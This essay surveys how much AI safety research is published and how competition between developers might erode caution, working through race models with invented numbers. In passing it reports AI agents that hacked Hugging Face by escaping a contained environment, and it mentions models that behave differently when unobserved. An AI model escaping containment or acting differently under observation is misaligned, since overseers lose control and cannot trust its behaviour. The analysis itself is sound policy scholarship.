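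The Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety* gives a deliberately broad definition of safety research as research focused on making AI systems work as intended in real conditions, with as few harmful side effects as possible. This covers resistance to malicious inputs, explanations of a system's outputs, undesired bias, alignment with human intentions, and monitoring and testing. Methods for detecting racial bias in credit scoring and for keeping self-driving cars from hitting pedestrians would both count. The definition excludes most research on privacy, theoretical arguments about what fairness means, and studies of AI research itself. Staff at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology labelled a sample of articles, and the Observatory used their labels to develop a classifier that it ran on all the English-language AI articles in its database.

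By this method, researchers published about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*. The figures on the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page now cover 2019 to 2024:

| Country | Safety articles | Share of all safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of most-cited safety articles |
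| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 4% |

If 11,829 articles are 21% of the safety articles, there were about 56,000 in total. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. Safety research would then be closer to 3% of the total than 2%, though this is a rough estimate from rounded figures.

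The American share of AI safety articles was 40% in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022, then 30% in the next edition and 21% in the latest. These figures do not show a collapse in American safety research. The American count fell from about 13,500 articles (30% of 45,000) to 11,829 between the last two editions. The latest edition replaced 2018 with 2024, which should have raised the count, since American output grew. The Observatory has revised its data on authors' affiliations, which probably explains much of the difference. Articles with no recorded country also stay in the worldwide total, which lowers every country's share.

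Carnegie Mellon published the most safety articles between 2019 and 2024 (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494). Microsoft had 326, IBM 241 and Amazon 194. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the ten companies with the most articles, the last of which is Baidu with 76. The Emerging Technology Observatory warns in its documentation that commercial research may never be made public, so article counts are a poor measure of how much safety work the two companies do.

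Another count covers 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. It defines safety more narrowly, leaving out fairness, truthfulness and general reliability, and uses a language model to classify each paper from its title and abstract. Even with this narrower definition, safety's share of papers grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include one of the three conferences. Safety research may be a small part of AI research overall but a much larger part of the papers at the most competitive conferences.

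### The divide between safety and ethics

Some researchers object to using "AI safety" to cover both bias and human extinction. The Semafor article *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that people in the field have both criticized and praised the term's expansion beyond existential risk.

Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, ask whether AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers collaborate. In their terms, safety researchers study problems such as deceptive AI systems and loss of control, while ethics researchers study bias, accountability and present harms. Some people in ethics think that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from harms that are already happening. Some engineers find ethics researchers' recommendations too vague to build into a system.

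Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those whose main subject was neither. This left 6,442 papers. Each paper's score is

safety keyword matches ÷ (safety keyword matches + ethics keyword matches).

A paper with a score of 1 counted as pure safety, a paper with a score of 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. For example, a paper that matched three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Authors were scored the same way, based on all their papers combined.

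The co-authorship network contains the 4,564 authors who wrote at least two of these papers. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors. If authors ignored the divide and the groups were about the same size, about half of collaborations would be within a group.

This figure probably exaggerates the divide. Roytburg and Miller say it covers authors who work exclusively on one subject. But under their scoring, someone with only safety papers cannot have co-written a paper with someone who has only ethics papers, because that paper would have to be both. Every collaboration between the groups must therefore involve a mixed author, whom the calculation apparently assigns to one side. Mixed authors make up 51% of the network.

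Writing a safety paper together also moves both authors' scores towards safety, so co-authors would look alike even if they had chosen each other without regard to subject. Roytburg and Miller compare their results with networks whose labels they shuffle at random, but shuffling removes this built-in similarity, so the comparison can't correct for it. A fairer test would score each pair of authors only on papers they didn't write together.

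Roytburg and Miller also measured how many co-authorship steps separate one author from another. They found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels. But a breakdown in the appendix shows that only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were connected within five steps, against 23.6% within safety. Ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another, which looks more like a loosely connected group beside a denser one than like two closed camps.

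### Testing whether a network is fragile

The abstract of *Mind the Gap!* attributes more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics research to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups.

Such concentration could make a network fragile. If only one person has written papers with members of two groups of researchers, her retirement would break the only link between them. Losing one of twenty such people would hardly matter. To test for fragility, researchers delete the best-connected authors from the network, a few at a time, and measure how much of it remains connected. They also need to run the same test on a random network, because almost any network becomes less connected when it loses its best-connected members.

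When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 authors with the most co-authors, the share of collaborations within the groups rose from 83.1% to 85.8%. After 400 removals, it was 90.7%. The best-connected authors seem to account for a disproportionate share of the collaborations between the groups.

The rest of the evidence for fragility is weaker. When the labels are shuffled, the top 5% of authors still lie on 86.4% of the paths, compared with 88.1% in the real data. So the concentration has little to do with safety and ethics in particular, and mostly reflects a few people writing papers with many others. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the paths through the top 1% of authors vanish after 100 authors are removed. But 1% of 4,564 is about 46 people, so those authors had probably all been removed, and the same thing happened in the random networks. The number of safety–ethics pairs still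 linked by a path after each removal would be more informative.

The divide is probably real, if shallower than the headline figure suggests. Nothing in the data connects it to commercial competition.

### Companies and universities in safety research

A small, preliminary dataset suggests that companies are insular in safety research. Two doctoral students in social science selected its 200 safety papers, dated 2015 to 2025, mainly from landmark papers, expert reading lists and online forums. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced more papers than any other institution, but elite universities had more ties to well-connected institutions.

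Over 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. Many of the people who linked its parts had worked at more than one institution, often moving between universities and companies in mid-career. Competition for staff may therefore create some of the links between organisations, because researchers who change jobs keep their ties to old co-authors.

The students published these results to ask for corrections, and readers found a possible bias. Many safety papers come from fellowship programmes that pair junior researchers with mentors from companies and elsewhere. Fellows may list their university as their affiliation, which would make universities look more central than they are. One reader estimated that including papers from these programmes would add several hundred more.

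The larger count of conference papers also makes companies look less isolated. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers in that count but led only 42, so they often contribute to papers led by others. The two datasets cover different papers and measure different things. A company can write most of its best-known safety papers alone while its employees join many outside projects.

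### Whether collaboration makes systems safer

Even close collaboration among safety researchers wouldn't show that AI systems were becoming safer. Developers may never use what the papers recommend. If they do, the research may also help them build more capable products. For example, training a model to follow human intentions can make it more useful to customers. A company that already cares about safety is also more likely to look for outside partners, so its systems might be safer than a rival's even if the partnerships had achieved nothing.

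The reverse is possible too. A developer could do excellent safety work in private and have few outside co-authors.

There are too few frontier developers for a convincing statistical comparison between companies, so researchers could test whether collaboration helps by tracking individual safety methods instead. They could take several hundred published methods, record whether each came from a company, a university or both, and check how soon developers reported using it. Comparing methods for the same problem from the same year would remove some of the other differences.

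Adoption would still not prove that a method reduced harm. To show that, outside testers would need to run the same tests on models with and without the method, which requires access that only the developer can give. Researchers could also study cases where collaboration changes for reasons unrelated to a developer's caution, such as a visa rule that keeps an academic partner away. If the developer's later models did worse on independent safety tests than those of similar developers, that would be much better evidence that collaboration improves safety than any co-authorship network.

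## Why competition might make developers less cautious

The argument that competition makes AI developers less cautious has four premises:

1. Arriving first is worth far more than arriving second.
2. Caution costs speed.
3. Much of the harm from a failure falls on others.
4. No other incentive outweighs these.

If all four are true, a developer with rivals will be less cautious than it would be alone, and less cautious than would be best for everyone, including the rivals.

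Each premise supports a different step of the argument. If arriving second is nearly as good as arriving first, a developer loses little by letting a rival go ahead, so it has no reason to give up caution for speed. If caution doesn't slow a developer down, it can be careful and still win. If a developer would bear all the harm from its own failure, it might still gamble to win, but there would be less reason to expect it to take more risk than is good for everyone. And if another incentive is stronger, such as the threat of lawsuits, the pressure to hurry exists but doesn't determine what the developer does.

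Developers sometimes rush for reasons unrelated to their rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience for the benefits, harm that falls on others, and competition itself. A monopolist could also be impatient and put the public at risk, so a rushed release is not by itself evidence that competition caused it.

### A race with one winner

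*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the argument as a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and some maximum μ equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so each unit of safety reduces its progress by one unit, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

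The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' systems have no effect. Each team's payoff is

- 1 if it wins and its AI is safe,
- 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI is safe,
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it.

Here *e* is enmity, or how much a team dislikes a rival's safe victory. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity doesn't require hatred. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the same model to companies and suggests that enmity might be low simply because the first-mover advantage is weak.

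Now suppose there are two teams, each of which knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. The follower has two options:

- It can undercut the leader and win, which is worth just under *s* − Δ.
- It can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s*.

Undercutting is better if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/*e* and no more. (If Δ/*e* is above 1, the leader can be totally safe.) The risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*:

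| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Gap of 0.1** | 90% | 80% |
| **Gap of 0.8** | 20% | 0% |

When the gap is 0.1 and enmity is 1, the leader would like to be totally safe, but then the follower could win with a safety level of 0.89. If the leader drops to 0.8, the follower can win with 0.69, and so on. This stops only when the leader reaches 0.1, because the follower can't go below zero. The follower never wins, but the leader abandons nearly all its precautions because it otherwise could.

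### When more teams, enmity or information raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk when teams know only their own capability, and when they don't know even that. These are the results from their formulas for μ = 2 and enmity 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
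| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The simplest case shows why more teams raise the risk. If no team knows anything about capabilities, all *n* teams choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε gains about ε*se*/μ from the better chance of winning. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous, but this matters only if it would have won anyway, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. The cost and the gain are equal when

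*s* = μ/(*en*).

More competitors can make each team less cautious, because a team that is less likely to win has less to lose by planning to take a risk if it does. When every team knows everyone's capability, a larger field instead reduces caution because it tends to narrow the gap between the top two teams, and the leader takes less care when its lead is smaller.

However, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only teams with low capability then take risks, and if capability matters a great deal compared with precautions (μ is large), such a team is less likely to win in a larger field. With μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

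Higher enmity always raises the risk unless teams are already completely safe, because it increases what a team loses when a rival succeeds. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5 in the two-team example with μ = 2, the risk falls from 42% to 23% when everyone's capability is known. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which companies promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. This narrows the difference between winning and losing, so it works like lower enmity. If companies value a donated dollar at 60 cents and pledge half of the prize, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625 under Bova and colleagues' formula. With a gap of 0.8 the risk then disappears, but with a gap of 0.1 it only falls from 90% to 84%.

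The most surprising result is that, in the two-team example, information about capabilities can only raise the risk. Teams that know nothing about capabilities are totally safe, so discovering that they are far apart can't make them any safer. But if they discover that they are close, they will start to undercut each other on safety.

When teams have less reason to be safe to begin with, sharing information can also reduce the risk. With μ = 0.5 and enmity 0.5, the risk for two teams is 50% if neither knows either capability, 78% if each knows only its own, and 67% if each knows both. In this case, teams that already know their own capabilities would be safer if they shared them.

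*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, argues that the case against sharing information about capabilities depends on an extreme assumption in the original model, that a team with even a tiny lead in score is certain to win. Emery and colleagues add luck, so that a team with a slightly higher score is only slightly more likely to win. A team then gains less by cutting safety. They find that as luck becomes more important, it often becomes safer for teams to know each other's capabilities, because teams that know they are far apart take fewer risks, while teams that don't know where they stand keep taking them.

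They also let the losers' systems cause harm, which seems more realistic because a company that finishes second can still release a dangerous product. For plausible parameter values, the overall risk is higher when it depends more on the losers. Losers tend to be weaker teams that cut more corners, and each team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, gives a reason to doubt that developers are safer when they don't know how far their rivals have got. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations. Emery and colleagues suggest that the project favoured speed partly because the United States didn't know how far Germany's bomb programme had got. Knowing may not have made the project much more cautious, though,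 as they also cite Daniel Ellsberg's account that it went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

### Racing towards a loss

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot decline to race, and it makes no difference whether the AI arrives next year or in thirty years. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the probability of "doom", an existential catastrophe, but slows the firm down and so reduces its chance of reaching AGI first.

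If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety. Each firm is more worried that another will build AGI first, so it moves some of its staff and computing power from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

As the number of firms grows, this risk reduces the expected value of reaching AGI. Above a critical number of firms, it is negative even for the firm that gets there first, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

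Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm 200, and whoever builds AGI has a 40% chance of causing one. Building it is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20,

so a firm with no rivals wouldn't try. But if a rival is going to build AGI anyway, staying out is worth −80, because the firm suffers the catastrophe without any chance of the prize. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it can expect

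0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 200 = −50.

That is a bad result, but better than −80. Joining would also push both firms to move faster, which would raise the risk. In this example, joining is still the better choice unless it raises the chance of catastrophe above 52%.

This might explain why some heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe while they spend billions of dollars on development. It also gives them a selfish reason to support a common rule, which would slow their rivals as well. Their support for such a rule doesn't show that they are sincere, since a company that wanted to keep out new competitors might ask for the same one.

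Giving every firm more computing power always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic if the number of firms is below the critical number, and more likely if it is above.

A plausible explanation is that the number of firms affects whether each firm wants to delay AGI. With few firms, AGI is worth having, and firms pursue speed partly to have it sooner. A firm that already expects to get there quickly gains little by going faster, so it puts more of any extra resources into safety. With many firms, the expected harm from AGI outweighs the expected benefit, so a firm goes slower than it otherwise would to postpone the danger. If extra resources mean that AGI will arrive soon whatever the firm does, going slower postpones the danger by less, and the firm puts more of the resources into speed.

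Limits on computing power would therefore delay AGI whether the industry had many firms or few, but they would make it safer with many firms and more dangerous with few. UChicago Harris reports that Dziuda favours combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support that gives those competitors room to pursue both safety and new capabilities.

### Whether arriving first is worth so much

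These models assume that being first is very valuable. Askell and colleagues list some of the advantages, such as customers who find it hard to switch, and AI may add others. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) points out that an early product attracts users, whose prompts and corrections can improve the next version and attract more users. A developer with the best programming model can also use it to build its next model faster than its rivals can build theirs.

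None of these advantages is certain to be large. Choi and colleagues cite research finding that the feedback from user data may be weak if rivals can get similar data or if additional data soon stops improving a model much. They also mention that the cost of frontier models is rising rapidly, which reduces the number of companies a market can support. This gives companies a reason to be among the largest, but not necessarily to be first.

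*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that there is no AI race with China. It argues that AI has no finish line, unless one country permanently disables the other, and that knowledge leaks so easily that a leader often helps its rivals catch up. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its own reasoning model.

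Companies can train a model on a rival's outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips. They think AI is different because it depends less on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. This argument is convincing for algorithms but less so for computing power, which depends on those chipmaking machines. Their examples show that methods spread within months, but don't show that every rival can afford to use them at the same scale.

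The best argument that an AI race could have a lasting winner is that AI systems might learn to improve themselves, so that even a small lead would quickly grow. Arbel and Tokson reply that a lasting advantage would require exponential growth. They instead expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity.

The importance of a short lead depends on how fast AI improves, not only on whether its growth is exponential. If two developers improve at the same exponential rate, one that is six months behind stays six months behind. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower, but if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Very fast growth could therefore make a short lead decisive for a while, even if the follower goes through the same stages six months later. Whether AI will improve that fast is still disputed,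 so it is also disputed whether the race has a finish line.

### Whether caution costs speed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety work always slows progress. In practice, some of it also improves the product, for example by stopping a model from inventing facts or deleting a customer's files. Such work may earn back what it costs, and competition would then encourage it.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a mechanism of this kind in a model of a supply chain where one company provides a language model and several others build competing products on it. Competition generally leads the product companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But the provider may invest too little, because it isn't fully paid for the benefits its safety work creates for others. This matters for frontier developers, many of which sell other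 businesses access to their models.

Markets probably reward safety best when customers can tell whether a product is safe and are harmed if it isn't. A business will notice if its assistant gives wrong answers, but it is much less likely to notice whether the same model could help a stranger design a weapon or would behave differently when no one was watching. Work on those dangers uses staff and computing power that could have gone into a more capable model, and delaying a release to finish testing gives rivals time to advance. Guarding against the most severe harms therefore probably does slow a developer down, although not all safety work does.

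How much a developer loses by being cautious also depends on the technology. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, μ measures how much capability matters compared with precautions. Raising μ always lowers the risk, unless the risk is already zero. When μ is close to zero, all teams abandon precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards methods for which taking risks brings little advantage. Shortening a safety test from a month to an afternoon would have a similar effect, because skipping it would then save almost no time.

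### Who bears the harm

The comparison also depends on the benefits of AI to others, not just the harm. Choi and colleagues begin with a single company that doesn't know whether its technology is safe. In their simplest version, the company has one chance to release the technology and can't test it first. Suppose a safe release earns the company 1 and gives consumers another 1, while an unsafe release harms society by 10. Releasing then benefits society on balance if the probability that the technology is unsafe is below 17%.

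If the company is liable for only 1 of the 10 units of harm, it will release the technology whenever the probability of harm is below 50%. If it is liable for 5, it will use the right threshold of 17%. If it is liable for all 10, the threshold drops to 9% and it will withhold some technology that would have been worth the risk, because it ignores the gain to consumers. So a company can be cautious enough without paying for all the harm, but it must be able to afford its share.

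Competing developers might cut safety even if a disaster would hurt their own staff and owners. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams lose everything in a disaster and still cut their safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, concluding that if a catastrophe would hit every competitor, its size has no deterrent effect at all, because the harm appears in all their payoffs and cancels out when they decide how early to deploy.

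The post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* seems to say the opposite. It argues that if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, each side would prefer to pause when the risk of catastrophe is above 10%, as long as the other side pauses too.

The two results apply to different situations. If no one else is building the technology, a developer that pauses removes the danger, so a greater danger gives it more reason to pause. If a rival will go ahead anyway, most of the danger remains and the developer that pauses gives up its chance of winning. Fear of catastrophe can therefore keep a race from starting but may do little to stop one that is under way.

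### Which results depend on a single decisive win

Economists who build these models could reply to Arbel and Tokson that whether a finish line exists matters less than whether developers believe in one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms think being first is enormously valuable, and firms that are wrong about this would behave the same way. Arbel and Tokson partly agree, since they warn that talk of a race can create one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that when one side races to AGI, its opponents become more likely to race. If the belief is false, though, correcting it could end the race, an option that isn't available if the prize is real.

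The modellers could also reply that a modest advantage is enough. In Choi and colleagues' model, two competing companies can each release their technology now or test it first and release it later. A company that releases early and alone keeps a share *k* of the market after its rival arrives, where *k* is more than half but less than all.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is unsafe, and that both companies' technologies are safe or neither is. A company with the whole market earns 1 in each period if the technology is safe and pays 4.5 if it is not. An early release then loses 0.1 on average in the first period (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5 = −0.1). Assume also that testing always reveals whether the technology is safe, and that later profits count as much as early ones. The two companies together would do best to wait. Their actual choices depend on *k*:

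- If *k* is above 62.5%, each company releases early whatever the other does.
- If *k* is between about 56% and 62.5%, each releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out.
- If *k* is below about 56%, both wait.

In one model of two competing companies, an advantage of 60% to 40% can be enough to cause a race to the bottom, even without a decisive win. The companies can also wait too long. If tests are poor and the two technologies are similar, each company may wait for the other to release first, because it can learn from the rival's release without taking the risk.

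Other results depend much more on a decisive win. The formula for the leader's safety, Δ/*e*, holds only if the smallest lead in score decides the whole contest and only the winner can cause a disaster. The finding that it is more dangerous for teams to know each other's capabilities also depends on small leads being decisive. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms race at a negative expected value because being first is worth so much and because a catastrophe would hurt even firms that had stayed out. An ordinary product failure seldom hurts firms that stayed out. In a contest that continues for years, companies can also respond to one another's behaviour, and models such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) let them slow down or speed up at any time.

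The argument that competition causes a race to the bottom is fairly robust for ordinary AI products, but it doesn't extend to catastrophic risks without further assumptions. Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe product after one period and that this ends the harm, so their model explains why a company might release a chatbot a few months too early. Explaining why a company would knowingly risk a catastrophe requires assuming either that the prize is much larger or that the company believes its rivals will take the same risk anyway.

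## When competing developers stay cautious

A developer that expects its rivals to take a risk anyway gains little by holding back. If it expects them to hold back for as long as it does, it may prefer to hold back too, even if it cares only about its own profits. Whether developers stay cautious depends on how likely a disaster is, how soon they notice a rival speeding up, how long the competition lasts, and whether customers can tell a careful developer from a careless one.

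### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two competing firms. Each firm can set its development speed anywhere from zero (pausing) to one (racing) and change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* that is slower than racing. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time, given that it hasn't occurred yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

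Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α when it races and shrinks at rate β when its rival races. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow at the net rate α − β when both race.

Suppose the firms are tied exactly on the threshold. They could race together forever, or they could pace, which here means advancing together at speed *g* so that they stay on the threshold. A profit of 1 that grows at rate *x* is worth 1/(*r* − *x*) today, where *r* is the discount rate, and a constant hazard has the same effect as a higher discount rate. So for each firm

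- pacing together is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)),
- racing together is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)).

Let α − β = 0.2, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3, with all rates per year. The values, in years of current profit, are:

| Hazard per year | Racing together | Pacing together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 5 |

Racing and pacing are equally good at a hazard of 0.1, which is roughly a 10% chance of disaster each year. Above that, both firms earn more by pacing. In general, pacing is better when the hazard λ is greater than (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra profit growth the firms get from racing.

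This comparison concerns what the firms would choose together, but a plan that is better for both can still fail if each would abandon it. Below a hazard of 0.1 it fails, because either firm could race instead and do at least as well as if both raced, whatever its rival did. Above 0.1, the firms can sustain the plan with a threat. Both pace, but if either speeds up, both race from then on. Neither can expect to gain by speeding up if its rival responds at once, because both would then be racing, which they like less than pacing together.

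The threat is credible only because racing can be an equilibrium too. Fudenberg and Koh show that it stops being one when λ is greater than (1 − *g*)α. A firm that slows to speed *g* loses (1 − *g*)α in profit growth, but regains (1 − *g*)β if its rival slows to the same speed. If the leading firm slows alone, it regains nothing, so it will slow only if the hazard it avoids is greater than the full (1 − *g*)α.

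This second cutoff depends on α itself, not just on α − β. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, it is 0.15, which gives three regions:

- Below 0.1, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- Between 0.1 and 0.15, both are equilibria.
- Above 0.15, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In the middle region, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe between states. Fiercer rivalry makes this region larger. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, each firm gains more from its own progress and loses more from its rival's. The comparison between both firms racing and both pacing is unchanged, so above 0.1 both still do better if both pace. But racing now remains an equilibrium up to 0.25.

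### How much protection self-interest gives

Firms that would pace starting at the threshold may not if they are already well above it. If they pause, their existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up, and meanwhile they give up growth. In the example, at a hazard of 0.2, tied firms will pause if safety can catch up within about 1.6 years, but will race forever if it would take longer.

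Faster safety progress makes caution easier to sustain, because firms that stay on the threshold can then move nearly as fast as firms that race. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the hazard at which pacing becomes worthwhile from 0.1 to 0.04, and the hazard at which racing stops being an equilibrium from 0.15 to 0.06.

Even so, only a very large risk deters these firms from racing. Both firms in the example still race at a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that would end the whole industry, a risk that would alarm almost everyone else. Rapid growth raises the risk they will accept. If racing added 50 percentage points to yearly profit growth, the hazard would have to exceed 0.5, or about a 39% chance of disaster within a year, before the firms preferred to pace. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits, and note that firms would be easier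 to restrain if they also cared about harm to society.

The most profitable plan for the firms may not be the safest either. When profits respond strongly enough to a firm's own progress, both firms can earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing. The fiercer rivalry above (α = 0.5 and β = 0.3) meets the conditions for this at a hazard of 0.12.

The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard and the threshold. Nobody knows either for real AI systems, and developers disagree about both. If one firm thinks the hazard is 0.05 and the other thinks it is 0.2, the more optimistic firm presumably decides the outcome, because either firm can end the pacing alone.

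### Why hidden progress weakens restraint

A threat to race works only if a firm notices that its rival has sped up. Developers use their newest models internally before they release them, so a rival may not learn of an advance until months later. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume that rivals see only what a firm has deployed.

A firm that breaks the plan can now race for a time *L* before its rival responds. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps even if its rival races from that point on. The longer the lag, the more tempting this is. From their formula, with *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3 as before, the longest lag at which pacing survives is:

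| Hazard per year | Weaker rivalry (α = 0.3, β = 0.1) | Fiercer rivalry (α = 0.5, β = 0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.105 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 0.12 | 2.4 years | 8 months |
| 0.15 | any lag | 1.8 years |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern seems robust. When the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile, a short period of secrecy can undo the pacing. When the danger is so large that a leader would slow down even against a racing rival, secrecy doesn't matter. When the danger is too small to make pacing worthwhile, even complete openness won't lead developers to pace themselves.

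Firms in the middle region would therefore benefit from a credible way to show each other what they are building. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside each company to follow its unreleased models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) commits Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving a team of such evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

The model probably understates the case for such access in one respect. It treats a system as harmless until the firm deploys it, but the agents that hacked Hugging Face broke out of a contained environment. If undeployed systems can cause a disaster, a firm that races in secret increases the risk before anyone else knows about it.

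### When information makes a race more dangerous

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams can become less safe when they know each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) helps explain the difference. It is the published version of the draft by Emery and colleagues, and recasts the race as one between two states that want a powerful but dangerous military technology.

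As in the draft, luck plays a part. If one state is ahead in performance by a gap *d*, it wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*md*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race (the higher it is, the less luck matters). With a gap of 0.1, the leader wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three cases as Armstrong and colleagues, in which capabilities are unknown to everyone, private to each state, or public. The unknown case is always at least as safe as the private one. A state that knows its capability is low may take risks in the hope of winning, whereas a state that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind has no particular reason to do so.

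In the main example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above that. When luck plays a larger role, states are more careful in both cases, but their caution increases faster when capabilities are public, because most of the danger then comes from close contests.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States couldn't check the claim, believed it was far behind and built up its own missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, publicly revealed a close contest, and the American government sped up its delayed satellite programme in response.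 These cases fit the model, but cases with a different lesson might fit it too. They give one example for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, and interpret each one after the fact.

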